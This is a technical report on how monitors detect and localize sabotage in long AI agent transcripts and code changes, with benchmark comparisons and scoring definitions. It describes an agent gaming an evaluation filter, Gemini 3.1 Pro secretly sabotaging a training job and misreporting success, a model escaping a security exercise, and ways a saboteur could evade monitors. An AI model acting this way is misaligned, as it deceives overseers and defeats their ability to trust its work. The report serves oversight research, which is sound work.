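# Locating sabotage inside long AI agent transcripts and code changes

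## The problem and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a code editor or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. The record of one run can be hundreds of entries long, and an agent can do one harmful thing even if nearly all of those entries are legitimate work. People who oversee agents cannot read everything, so they leave much of the reading to monitors, which are models or programs that read an agent's record and judge whether the agent did anything harmful.

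A monitor can output a verdict on the whole run ("this run is suspicious") or a pointer to a place inside it ("step 61 is the problem"). A verdict is enough to decide whether to hold the work back, rerun it or send it to a person. A pointer gives that person somewhere to look and something to repair, but a monitor can point to the wrong step even when its verdict on the run is correct. Whether oversight should rely on verdicts or pointers is an open question that depends on how well monitors produce each and how much work each creates for the people who check them.

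In an invented example, a research team asks an agent to speed up its evaluation pipeline, the code that runs a model through a set of test cases and computes a score. The agent takes 156 steps and changes 600 lines in 12 files, and almost all of this work is what the team wanted. But at step 61 it narrows the filter that selects which cases to score, so the pipeline skips cases that the model under test fails. At step 90 the agent reruns the evaluation, and the score rises implausibly. At step 150 it merges the change into the team's main codebase. The pipeline is now faster, but it overstates the score of any model that fails some of the cases.

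The benchmark in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) includes 86 failed coding runs that average about 120 steps. Some agent runs are much longer. In 2026, Anthropic published a transcript of about 1,880 actions in which its model Claude Mythos 5 got out of a misconfigured security exercise and attacked real systems.

### What a flag can point to

A transcript is the full record of an agent's run: the instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for auditing agent runs, stores each transcript as a sequence of messages with four roles. The system message describes the task and the tools, the user message holds the human's instructions, agent messages hold a thought and an action, and environment messages hold what the tools returned. In the invented case, step 61 would be an agent message with a sentence or two of reasoning and a command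 that edits a file.

In this report, a step is one recorded entry, such as a message or a tool call, but other sources define steps differently. Wang and colleagues' formal notation counts the agent's state, its action and the resulting observation as one step, while Anthropic numbers the actions and groups each piece of reasoning with the action that follows it. The same edit can therefore have different step numbers in different tools.

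A code change is the set of added, altered and deleted lines that someone submits for review. Programmers also call it a diff, or a pull request, after the feature that packages it on the code-hosting site GitHub. Reviewers of a pull request can go through its commits (saved batches of edits), changed files and diff, according to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*. A code change shows the result of the agent's work but leaves out most of the steps that led to it. A reviewer of the invented change sees the narrowed filter as one altered line among 600 and may never learn that the score jumped at step 90.

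A flag can attach to units of very different size:

| Unit | What it covers | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The whole transcript | All 156 steps |
| Span | A stretch treated as one unit, from a few tokens to several steps | Steps 58 to 63, around the edit |
| Step | One recorded entry | Step 61 |
| File | One file in the code change | The file with the filter, 1 of 12 |
| Line | One line of code | The altered condition, 1 of 600 |
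| Token | A word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes | The term that makes the condition too narrow |

"Span" has another meaning in Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, part of the documentation for Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for scanning transcripts. There, the word refers only to one invocation of an agent, a tool or a scorer.

Existing tools produce flags that cover different amounts of material. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, flags whole transcripts. It has three models review each one and combines their scores into one number, and NIST (2025) reports the transcripts whose average confidence score is at least 5. According to Meridian Labs, a result in Inspect Scout comes with an explanation and links to the messages it concerns. GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request* explains that reviewers can comment on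 a whole pull request, a file or a line. The monitor used in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), labels both whole runs and single actions.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, point out that a scanner can spot a tool timeout in a single tool call but may need the whole conversation to spot an inconsistency. The filter edit falls somewhere between these. It looks like an ordinary line of code on its own, but it becomes suspicious next to the instruction, which asked only for speed, and the score at step 90. Dubois and colleagues also advise making a scanner cite the relevant section, for instance with line numbers, because scanners sometimes report things that are plainly not in the transcript. So a pointer adds to a verdict and can also be used to check it.

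### Detection, localization and how to count them

Detection means deciding whether a record contains a fault, and localization means naming the step, line or token where the fault lies. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, an auditor given a finished run outputs a label *y* (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and a set of pairs (*t*, *c*), where *t* is the number of a risky step and *c* is the type of risk. The set is empty if *y* is 0. For the invented case, a good answer would be *y* = 1 and one pair with *t* = 61, though under a different definition of the faulty step, *t* could be 90 or 150.

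Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 runs, of which 10 contain sabotage. It flags 28 runs, and 8 of those are sabotaged.

- Recall is the share of real faults that the monitor flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 8 of 28, or about 29%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean runs that the monitor flags anyway: 20 of 990, or about 2%.

If the monitor also identifies the right step in 4 of the 10 sabotaged runs, it detects 80% of the sabotage and localizes 40%. Precision and recall can be measured for locations as well as for whole runs. A monitor that marks five lines of the invented code change, including the filter, has 100% recall and 20% precision.

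Precision depends on how common the fault is. If the same monitor checks 1,000 runs of which 750 are faulty, with the same recall and false positive rate, it raises 600 correct flags and about 5 wrong ones. Its precision is now 99%, although the monitor has not improved. Test sets are often more like this second batch. In HINTBench, for example, 400 of the 536 synthetic runs are risky.

Outside test sets, serious harm can be very rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases like the Mythos 5 one. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found four already known incidents, spanning seven runs, and nothing else as severe. The first pass looked for internet access rather than harm, so nobody would expect its flags to be precise. But a 2% false positive rate would produce more than nine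 million false alarms on a collection of that size.

### Sabotage and honest error

Sabotage is a deliberate act that damages the work while appearing to be part of it. The edit at step 61 could be sabotage or a mistake. The agent might have meant to skip crashed test cases because they waste time, and written a condition that also skips failed ones. The altered line, the jump in the score and the merge would be the same either way. A monitor that marks the line has found the fault but has not established whether it was deliberate.

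Researchers who collect real incidents constantly have to judge whether an agent acted deliberately or made a mistake. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of publicly reported cases, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing an aim of its own, or it may have misread or lost track of its instructions. The study's automated classifier is instructed to treat uncertain cases as mundane errors. That seems a sensible default for counting scheming incidents, though it will leave out some deliberate acts that look like mistakes.

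Other definitions leave out motive. NIST defines cheating on an evaluation by whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, and does not try to determine what the model understood. AISI also uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deception. "Sabotage" has wider and narrower uses too. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, covers a model that alters safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". The company's August 2026 risk report has a narrower threat model, which excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Two figures for "sabotage" may therefore measure different things.

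When investigators do try to establish intent, they rely mostly on evidence outside the faulty line. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) consider what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how it behaved in nearby runs. In one of their simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objects to an experiment that will remove certain internal representations from a model during training. It puts a file of zeros where the training job expects the real data. The job finishes normally but removes none of the representations, and Gemini reports success. A forgotten placeholder file could have had the same effect, but Gemini's reasoning before the act ("The key, then, is to intervene subtly") and its summary, which leaves out the file, rule out an accident.

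Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs of that scenario. It hid the intervention in 11 of them and told the team in the other 8. The open interventions were still unauthorized, but they do not count as sabotage in the narrow sense because Gemini disclosed them. Whether an intervention counts as sabotage may therefore also depend on a message sent long after the edit.

Written reasoning is often missing or unreliable. In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, models frequently did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. It later retracted this claim about intent, concluding that it should not have made such strong claims based on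 what Claude said it believed. One reason was an experiment in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 looked at each tool output from the incident separately and judged 79% of them to be probably from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times.

The location is still useful, since the team in the invented case needs to repair the filter whatever the agent intended. But the team's next step depends on the motive. The team needs better tests if the agent was careless, and has reason to distrust the other 599 lines if the agent skewed the results on purpose.

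### What honest errors can stand in for

Most of the evidence on localization comes from honest errors or from faults that researchers planted, and in the two benchmarks described here, nobody is trying to get past a reviewer. The benchmark in *TRAJDEBUG* consists of 486 failed runs in which human annotators marked the critical error. HINTBench starts mostly from safe synthetic runs, inserts faults at one to three points in each, and keeps only the runs that all three human annotators accept. Its runs average 24 steps, and it covers only failures with serious consequences, such as a payment to the wrong account.

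Natural sabotage is hard to collect. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments designed to tempt them to misbehave, and the models did so in about 2 to 3% of runs. The study attributes many of those cases to "overeagerness", in which the model plays its role or pursues its goal too hard. The rate tended to fall close to zero in more realistic environments without nudges towards misbehaviour.

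Some findings about honest errors should also apply to sabotage, because they concern how a transcript is read, not the agent's motive. The clearest is the delay between a fault and its symptoms. In *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failed coding runs, 81% of the wrong guesses about where the error occurred fall later than the true step, and the average delay is 14.5 steps. Early errors are hard to locate because the run shows no clear change from correct to incorrect behaviour. The invented case has a similar delay, with the edit at step 61 and the first symptom at step 90. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model decided between actions 60 and 69 to upload a malicious software package, but managed to publish it only around action 1,400.

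Other findings are less safe to transfer. In a failed run the reader already knows that something went wrong, whereas the invented run ends with a faster pipeline and a better score. An honest agent also has no reason to hide what it did. *TRAJDEBUG* finds errors by looking for conflicts with the instructions, the earlier history, the feedback from the environment or the agent's own reasoning. A competent saboteur would try to avoid such conflicts, and could make the edit somewhere inconspicuous and write a plausible reason beside it. Accuracy on honest errors therefore probably overstates accuracy on deliberate ones. This may not always hold. In the Gemini case the agent wrote down its plan, so a monitor with access to its reasoning would have had more evidence than an honest bug usually provides.

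## Deciding which step is the answer and how to score a guess

An evaluator must decide which step is the answer before scoring a monitor's guess. In the invented case, the answer could be the edit to the filter at step 61, the implausible rise in the score at step 90 or the merge at step 150. Different benchmarks would label different steps, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

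### Four definitions of the faulty step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs by teams of AI agents, and with it a definition that later work has reused. Let τ be a transcript and Z(τ) its outcome, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Take a mistaken action at step *t*, replace it with a correct one, keep everything before it and let everything after it go correctly. Call the result τ[t]. The mistake is decisive if the original run fails and the altered run succeeds. Where several mistakes qualify, the earliest one is the answer:

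decisive error step = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[t]) = 0 }

The invented run looks like a success, so "failure" here must mean that the pipeline reports wrong scores. A correct filter at step 61 would have prevented that, and the agent made no earlier mistake, so the answer is step 61. *TRAJDEBUG* defines critical errors the same way.

The formula has a gap, though. Suppose the agent had also made a typo at step 20 and fixed it at step 25. Correcting the typo and letting everything afterwards go correctly would produce a sound pipeline too, because "everything afterwards" includes step 61. Read literally, the formula picks step 20. Annotators would presumably ignore the typo anyway, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, rule it out explicitly. Their root cause is the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error which is still unrepaired when the run ends:

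root-cause step = min { t : step t introduces a decisive error that nobody repairs by the end }

Step 20 is eliminated, which leaves step 61. LongRCA also has rules for work that one agent passes to another. If a planning agent had told a coding agent to skip failed cases and the coding agent had obeyed, the root cause would be the instruction. If the coding agent had instead departed from a sound instruction, the root cause would be the edit.

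A different approach is to ask when the run was lost. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, introduce a benchmark called TraceElephant, whose answer is the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

inevitable-failure step = min { t : Z(τ≤t + τ′) = 1 for every feasible continuation τ′ }

Here τ≤t is the transcript up to step *t*, and τ′ is any way the run could continue from there. The agent could still have restored the filter up to step 149. The merge at step 150 puts the faulty code into use, so that step is the answer if a merge counts as irreversible. A team that can easily undo merges might say that the run never reached an irreversible step.

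Nobody can check every continuation, so *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often they succeed by restarting the agent many times from the same point. It defines V(h) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from history *h*. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in V, and the point of no return is the first step from which V stays below 15%, with 95% confidence.

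These estimates are hard to use for sabotage because they describe the agent's own chance of success. An agent that set out to skew the evaluation had little chance of delivering a sound pipeline even at step 1. V might then be close to zero throughout, with no drop at step 61.

The last candidate is the first visible sign of trouble. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels this step in failed coding runs, along with the decisive error and the "lock-in", after which the run never recovers. In one run, the agent tries to enter a code repository at step 2. The command fails without an error message, and the agent starts building a website in the wrong directory. By step 6 it is locked into that directory. The first visible sign comes only at step 23, when a tool reports that the directory is "not a git repository".

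In the invented case, the first visible sign is the score at step 90, which rises too far. Shen and colleagues' automatic rule would find no symptom in this run because it counts only explicit signals, such as an error message or a failing test. In their main experiment, the rule found no symptom in 7 of the 47 failed runs.

### Blame, intervention and alerting

The definitions answer different questions, and each is useful for a different job.

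| Definition | Question it answers | Invented case | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | Which earliest correction would have saved the run? | Step 61 | Blame and repair |
| Unrepaired root cause | Where did the lasting error enter? | Step 61 | Blame and repair |
| Inevitable failure | When was it too late? | Step 150 | Intervention |
| First visible sign | When could an observer have noticed? | Step 90 | Alerting |

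Step 61 is the answer for anyone who wants to repair the pipeline or find out who damaged it. To design a system that interrupts agents, one needs to know the deadline, which is step 150. It makes sense to measure an alarm's delay from step 90, since it would be unfair to penalize silence before there was anything to notice. A very attentive monitor could still have questioned the edit at step 61, because the team had asked only for speed.

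In practice the first sign often appears after the deadline, so an alarm triggered by a visible sign would often come too late to save the run. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models, with a median length of 27 steps. They put the median decisive error at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first sign at about step 16.

There is also less time to intervene than those medians suggest. Within a run, the median gap between error and lock-in is one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the runs only up to a given step, it flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

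The invented case is more favourable, because the score jumps 60 steps before the merge. But those figures come from honest errors, whose timing nobody chose. A saboteur could remove the warning by merging the change before rerunning the evaluation.

Two benchmarks for assigning responsibility can still give different answers. Suppose a second agent is assigned to review the change and approves it at step 149. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the run was recoverable until that approval. Under LongRCA's rules, a reviewer's failure to catch the error never replaces the step that introduced it, so the answer is still step 61. LongRCA's rule seems better for investigating sabotage, since the other rule directs attention away from the agent that did the harm. Chen and colleagues' rule is useful for finding the safeguard that should have stopped it.

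Some failed runs have no single faulty step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sets aside a class of "diffuse" failures, which have no single decisive mistake. Conversely, 71% of the successful runs in Zhao and colleagues' data recovered from at least one error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which covers agents that search for information and write up an answer, reports errors in 36.9% of successful runs. A real error is therefore weak evidence that a run failed, and weaker evidence of sabotage. A saboteur could also spread the damage over several edits that each look harmless, in which case naming any single step would be an incomplete answer.

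### How far people agree

Finding the step takes a long time even with a fixed definition. Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the 184 logs in Who&When, a total of about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. LongRCA's runs are much longer, with a median of 145 steps, and a typical annotation took 30 to 40 minutes. At that pace, its 1,343 main-stage annotations would have taken roughly 700 to 900 hours.

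LongRCA has the most detailed figures on agreement between annotators. Its 22 annotators, all graduate students in computer science, worked independently and named both a responsible agent and a root-cause step. Two or three of them labeled each of 294 runs, which gives 310 pairs of labels to compare.

| Pairs of annotators | Same step | Within five steps | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
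| All 310 pairs | 40.3% | 50.3% | 38.1% |
| 205 pairs that named the same agent | 59.0% | 67.3% | 24.4% |
| 105 pairs that named different agents | 3.8% | 17.1% | 64.8% |

The annotators disagreed mainly about which error mattered, not about exactly where an error started. Of the 185 pairs that chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other. Annotators who blamed the same agent usually chose the same step, while those who blamed different agents typically chose steps 42 apart.

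Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs because of unclear causes, invalid labels or weak evidence. The final labels are probably better than one student's, but there is no estimate of how much better. A model that matches the final label in 40% of runs may agree with it about as often as a second student would, so 100% is not a realistic target.

Uncertain labels can still show which of two methods is better. Zhang, Feng and colleagues rescored six search methods 10,000 times, each time picking one annotator's label at random for every run. The same method always had the most exact matches.

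Other benchmarks report higher agreement, using statistics on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. Zhao and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. But their two annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, and people who correct a shared draft tend to agree more than people who label from scratch.

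Part of the disagreement may come from information missing from the logs. Chen and colleagues examined the Who&When logs, which show what each agent wrote but not the full input it received, and concluded that in at least 21% of cases a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log. The problem could be worse for sabotage, because an edit that looks malicious may have followed an instruction that the log does not contain.

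Models do not agree with each other much better than people do. Shen and colleagues asked several models to name the first mistake in coding runs. Leaving aside two closely related GPT-6 models, the most similar pair chose the same step in 21 of 57 runs. The two GPT-6 models matched in 52 of 57, probably more because of their common origin than because the answer was clear. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, matched on 15 of 30 failed runs. Both GPT-6 models also flagged mistakes in at least 8 of 10 successful runs, where the outcome gave no reason to look for one.

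Agreement on a label would not show that the labeled step caused the failure, either. Shen and colleagues found no drop in the agent's chance of success at 107 of the 162 steps that four models named in failed runs. Only 7 labels fell on the decisive drop. There was also no drop at the step the human annotator labeled in 5 of the 10 cases that the researchers could check. The experiment used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step, so it could miss a small drop. These figures also cover only 47 failed runs by one of the two open-weight agents in the study. Still, the results suggest that many labels mark a step that looks like a mistake but did not change the run's likely outcome.

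### The same error with two locations

Labeling every error avoids having to pick a single cause. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels 841 errors in 148 transcripts, or about 5.7 per transcript. Each label is attached to a span, which is one unit of activity in the logging format, such as a call to a model or tool. A span is close to what this report calls a step.

But annotators still need a rule for where an error belongs, and they did not always follow the same one. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcript in which an agent repeatedly tries to scroll down a web page. The model writes invalid arguments for the scrolling tool, and the tool returns an error. The annotators assigned the error to the tool call in steps 4 and 5, but in steps 6 and 7 they assigned the same error to the model call that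 wrote the arguments. They also changed its severity from medium to low between steps 5 and 6.

A monitor that consistently follows either rule will lose points. If it always marks the model, it will match the labels in steps 6 and 7 but miss those in steps 4 and 5, even though it found the same error each time.

The categories cause similar trouble. TRAIL has one category for deviating from the task and another for doing something other than the task. In another transcript, the same model call has both labels for the same behaviour, answering without using the search tool. Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks, which scores its own product on TRAIL, so they have an interest in how people read the benchmark. But the scrolling example is easy to verify from the labels they reproduce.

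This inconsistency would matter little to an overseer looking for sabotage, since the model call and the tool call are next to each other and a reviewer would read both. But it distorts the score, because a guess one entry away counts as a complete miss.

### Scoring a guess

The strictest rule is exact step accuracy, the share of faulty transcripts in which the predicted step *p* is the labelled step *a*. With a tolerance of *k* steps, a guess counts as correct when |p − a| ≤ k. A tolerance of one step would accept a guess that confuses a model call with the tool call next to it.

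Both scores need a comparison with random guessing. On a log with *T* steps, a random guess is exactly right with probability 1/T. Who&When has two groups of logs, and random guessing scores 19.06% on the short logs, which have at most ten steps, and 4.16% on the others. When GPT-4o read each short log in one go, it named the right step in 12.5% to 13.5% of cases, worse than chance. Its best score on the longer logs was 8.8%, about twice the chance rate.

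Tolerance makes length matter even more. This table assumes that the fault is equally likely to be at any step.

| Way of guessing | 10-step log | 156-step log |
|---|---|---|
| Random step, exact match | 10% | 0.6% |
| Random step, within five | 80% | 7% |
| Always the middle step, within five | 100% | 7% |

On the ten-step log, a program that always answers "step 5" without reading the log gets full marks under tolerance scoring. Zhang, Yin and colleagues left their short logs out of the tolerance scores for this reason.

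The same tolerance changes little on the 156-step log. It accepts at most 11 steps, and the symptom at step 90 comes 29 steps after the edit at step 61. A monitor that answers "step 90" scores zero with or without the tolerance, although a person who started reading there might work back to the filter quite quickly. A fixed tolerance also makes benchmarks hard to compare. The LongRCA paper points out that the median log has 10 steps in Who&When and 145 in LongRCA, so "within five steps" covers most of the median log in the first and only a small part of it in the second. The paper uses exact matches as its main measure.

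The choice of tolerance can also change which method wins. On the longer Who&When logs, judging one step at a time did best when a guess had to be within one step of the answer, scoring 14.7% against 12.1% for reading the whole log at once. When a guess could be up to five steps away, reading the whole log did better, scoring 43.1% against 33.6%. The first comparison matters more to someone who wants to revert a single edit, and the second to someone who will read the surrounding steps anyway. For long transcripts, a tolerance set as a share of the length would be easier to compare across logs than a fixed number of steps.

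When a transcript has several labelled steps, the score has to compare two sets. F1 combines precision and recall, counted here over steps, into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose annotators label steps 61, 90 and 150 in the invented case, and a monitor marks 58, 61, 90 and 120. Two of its four marks are right, so precision is 50%. The monitor found two of the three labelled steps, so recall is 67%. F1, which combines precision and recall, is 57%. Marking all 156 steps would give perfect recall but an F1 of about 4%.

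Precision alone is easier to exploit. Madvil and colleagues define TRAIL's "localization accuracy" as the share of predicted locations that match a labelled error. A monitor that marked only step 61 would score 100% on that measure despite missing two of the three labelled steps, while its F1 would be 50%. TRAIL also reports an F1 score, but it measures whether a model named the right categories of error, not whether it located them. A monitor can score high on either measure while missing most of the faulty steps.

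### Planted and natural faults

Researchers can avoid much of the labelling work by planting the faults themselves. If they insert an error at step 61, they already know where it is, so experts don't have to spend 84 hours reading or argue about which mistake mattered most. Planting faults also allows much larger test sets. The LongRCA paper's survey of benchmarks lists 12,326 runs for Who&When Pro, which uses planted errors, and 1,140 for LongRCA, which uses natural failures.

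But the two sets are hardly comparable. People reviewed only 100 of the Who&When Pro runs, and the runs in that set average 7.5 steps, against 156.3 in LongRCA. In runs that short, a random guess would be right about one time in eight, and nearly every guess would be within five steps of the answer. A planted error also may not be the cause of the failure. The agent might repair it, or fail later for an unrelated reason, and a label based only on the insertion would then be wrong. The planted step may also differ in style from the steps around it, which could let a monitor find it without understanding what it did.

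Natural failures avoid these artefacts and include the long delays that make real errors hard to trace, but they are subject to the disagreement described above. TRAIL's coding runs fall in between. Deshpande and colleagues did not insert errors, but they limited the agent's output length and used prompts that forced it to explore, partly to provoke mistakes. The agent made the errors itself, though it may have made more of them than it would have in ordinary work.

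None of these benchmarks tests the same method on both planted and natural faults under matched conditions, so it is unclear how well a score on one predicts a score on the other. This matters for sabotage because natural cases are rare and most tests will have to use planted ones. Planted sabotage has the advantage of a definite origin, whereas people may disagree about where an honest failure began. But a researcher who inserts a fault at a random point in a finished run leaves the surrounding steps unchanged, while a saboteur would choose the point with a reviewer in mind and could make later steps consistent with the fault.

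## How well monitors judge a whole transcript

The simplest way to build a monitor is to put a whole transcript into a language model's prompt, describe what counts as harm and ask for a verdict. In HINTBench, Wang and colleagues test models this way. Their detection prompt explains the transcript format and lists five kinds of violation, such as going beyond what the user authorized or treating a failed tool call as a success. The model comments briefly on each kind and ends with "Verdict: safe" or "Verdict: unsafe", with instructions to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt. Given a second prompt, the model also lists the step numbers where violations occur, with a category of violation for each.

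With the whole run in one prompt, the model can compare any two parts of it, such as the invented case's filter edit and the later jump in score. HINTBench measures how well models do this, but its runs are fairly short and contain honest errors rather than sabotage.

### Verdicts and locations in HINTBench

The benchmark has 596 transcripts, which average 24 steps and contain 978 faulty steps. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 60 of them, half safe and half risky, from patterns in internal audits of office agents. They generated the other 536 from hand-written descriptions of 30 environments, such as banking and travel booking. A model drafts an outline of a safe run and expands it into a transcript. To add faults, the pipeline changes the action, tool call or report at one to three points in the outline, then expands the altered outline into a new transcript. The steps after a fault can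 therefore be consistent with it, unlike when a researcher inserts a fault into a finished run.

After automatic checks, the three annotators judged 1,147 candidates. They agreed on 816 and accepted 685 of those. The final 536 come from these 685. In one run, the user tells the agent to cancel a meeting, then says in the same message not to, because an external partner is involved. The agent cancels it anyway. In another, the mail server times out, but the agent reports that it has sent the email.

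A predicted step counts as correct if it is within three steps of a labelled one, and each prediction can match only one label. The localization score is the F1 over steps. The detection score averages two F1 scores, one for recognizing unsafe runs and one for recognizing safe runs. These are the results on the 536 generated transcripts, with localization measured on the five broad categories:

| Reader | Detection score | Risky runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Localization score | Localization score if the category must match |
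|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 94.5% | 11.0% | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 87.5% | 24.3% | 59.4 | 45.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.1 | 83.0% | 15.4% | 55.9 | 43.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 75.8% | 11.8% | 56.6 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 85.5% | 40.4% | 56.2 | 44.4 |

People were only about 11 points better than the best model at detection, but 30 points better at localization. Their scores are probably higher than they would be on real failures, because the evaluators trained alongside the annotators and the benchmark leaves out every run on which the annotators disagreed. Annotators agreed on the step far less often in LongRCA, which has natural failures and much longer runs.

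The detection scores look less impressive when risky runs are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 runs were risky, fewer than 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags would be correct. The instruction to lean towards "unsafe" may cause some of the false alarms. A prompt with a higher bar for flagging would presumably reduce them but miss more risky runs.

A generous tolerance of three steps also raises the localization scores. If faults were spread evenly over a 24-step run, a random guess would fall within three steps of a particular fault about 27% of the time. Risky runs contain 2.3 faults on average, and with two faults a random guess would be close enough to at least one 47% of the time. The models do better than chance, but a score of 59 does not mean they understood 59% of the faults.

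Asking for locations also changed the verdicts. With the localization prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection score fell from 80.3 to 68.2 and GPT-5.5's fell from 72.4 to 62.3, while the score of Baidu's ERNIE-5 rose from 73.4 to 79.5. Depending on the model, a team that wants both a verdict and a location may therefore need to ask for them separately.

Letting the models reason for longer did not help much. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score for locating faults slightly, from 56.5 to 58.4, but lowered its detection score from 73.0 to 68.8. Small classifiers built as safety filters did worse at detection than most of the general models. ShieldGemma-9B flagged 0.25% of the risky runs, while AgentDoG-Qwen-7B flagged 96% of them but also 93% of the safe ones. Wang and colleagues ran each filter with its original prompt, so the filters might do better if adapted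 to the task.

### Why a correct verdict can come with the wrong step

A monitor needs to find only one fault to judge a risky run correctly. If a run has two faults and the monitor has an independent 59% chance of finding each, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.41² = 0.83). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar results, locating 58.6% of the faults and, with the other prompt, flagging 87.5% of the risky runs. Much of the gap between detection and localization could therefore come from runs with several faults. An agent that does one harmful thing in hundreds of steps gives the monitor only one fault to find, so HINTBench may overstate how easily monitors would detect it.

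A monitor can also reach the right verdict by detecting a consequence of the fault. In the invented case, a monitor that flags the score at step 90 can correctly call the run suspicious without having detected the filter. Wang and colleagues' experiment with incomplete runs suggests that models rely heavily on what comes after the first risky action. They cut off each of the 400 risky runs after that action and mixed them with 400 partial transcripts of safe runs. GPT-5.5 had the best detection score, 64.4, and flagged 45% of the cut-off risky runs, compared with 85.5% of the complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 87.5% to 40.3%.

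Some of this drop is to be expected, because the cut removes any second or third fault along with the consequences of the first. The models also flagged partial runs less often in general, including safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 6.5% of the safe partial runs, compared with 24.3% of the complete safe runs. Still, a monitor's score on finished transcripts is a poor guide to whether it would catch a harmful action in time to stop it.

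Some faults are harder to locate because the evidence is split between the faulty step and earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 25% of the steps at which the agent exceeded its authorization, but 64% of those at which the agent stated something false or unsupported about the outside world. To find an unsupported claim, the model has to check it against earlier tool outputs or notice that the agent never looked the fact up. An unauthorized booking is easier to recognize from the request and the action alone.

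The more recent *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) scores the timing of flags directly, although it covers misuse rather than sabotage. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts include some in which an agent carries out somebody else's harmful goal, either because the user requests it in harmless-looking pieces or because a tool's output contains a malicious instruction. Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. The monitor gets credit if its first flag falls between those points, but not if it flags message 1 or message 71.

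Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, most of which produce a suspicion score at many points in the run. They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on requests split into pieces and 0.99 on malicious instructions in tool outputs. But all the monitors did poorly on the split requests when their first flag had to fall inside the harm window, even though the median window was 10 messages wide. One plausible reason is that a series of odd requests can raise suspicion before the agent does anything harmful.

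The benchmark also shows why a monitor should judge the agent's actions and not just the text in the transcript. Monitors that looked for harmful content scored only 0.52 on malicious instructions in tool outputs, a test where the harmless transcripts contain the same instructions but the agent refuses to follow them. Looking for harmful content would presumably help even less with sabotage, where the request is innocent and the harm comes from the agent.

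### Misses in long transcripts

HINTBench runs are short compared with real coding sessions, whose transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. Earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. There was already reason to expect monitors to do worse on longer transcripts. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found that models get worse as their input grows, even on very simple tasks such as copying a series of repeated words. Chroma, which published the study, sells a search database for AI applications and so benefits from doubts about long inputs. But *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports a similar decline in four leading open models on search tasks, where long inputs led to premature and uncertain answers.

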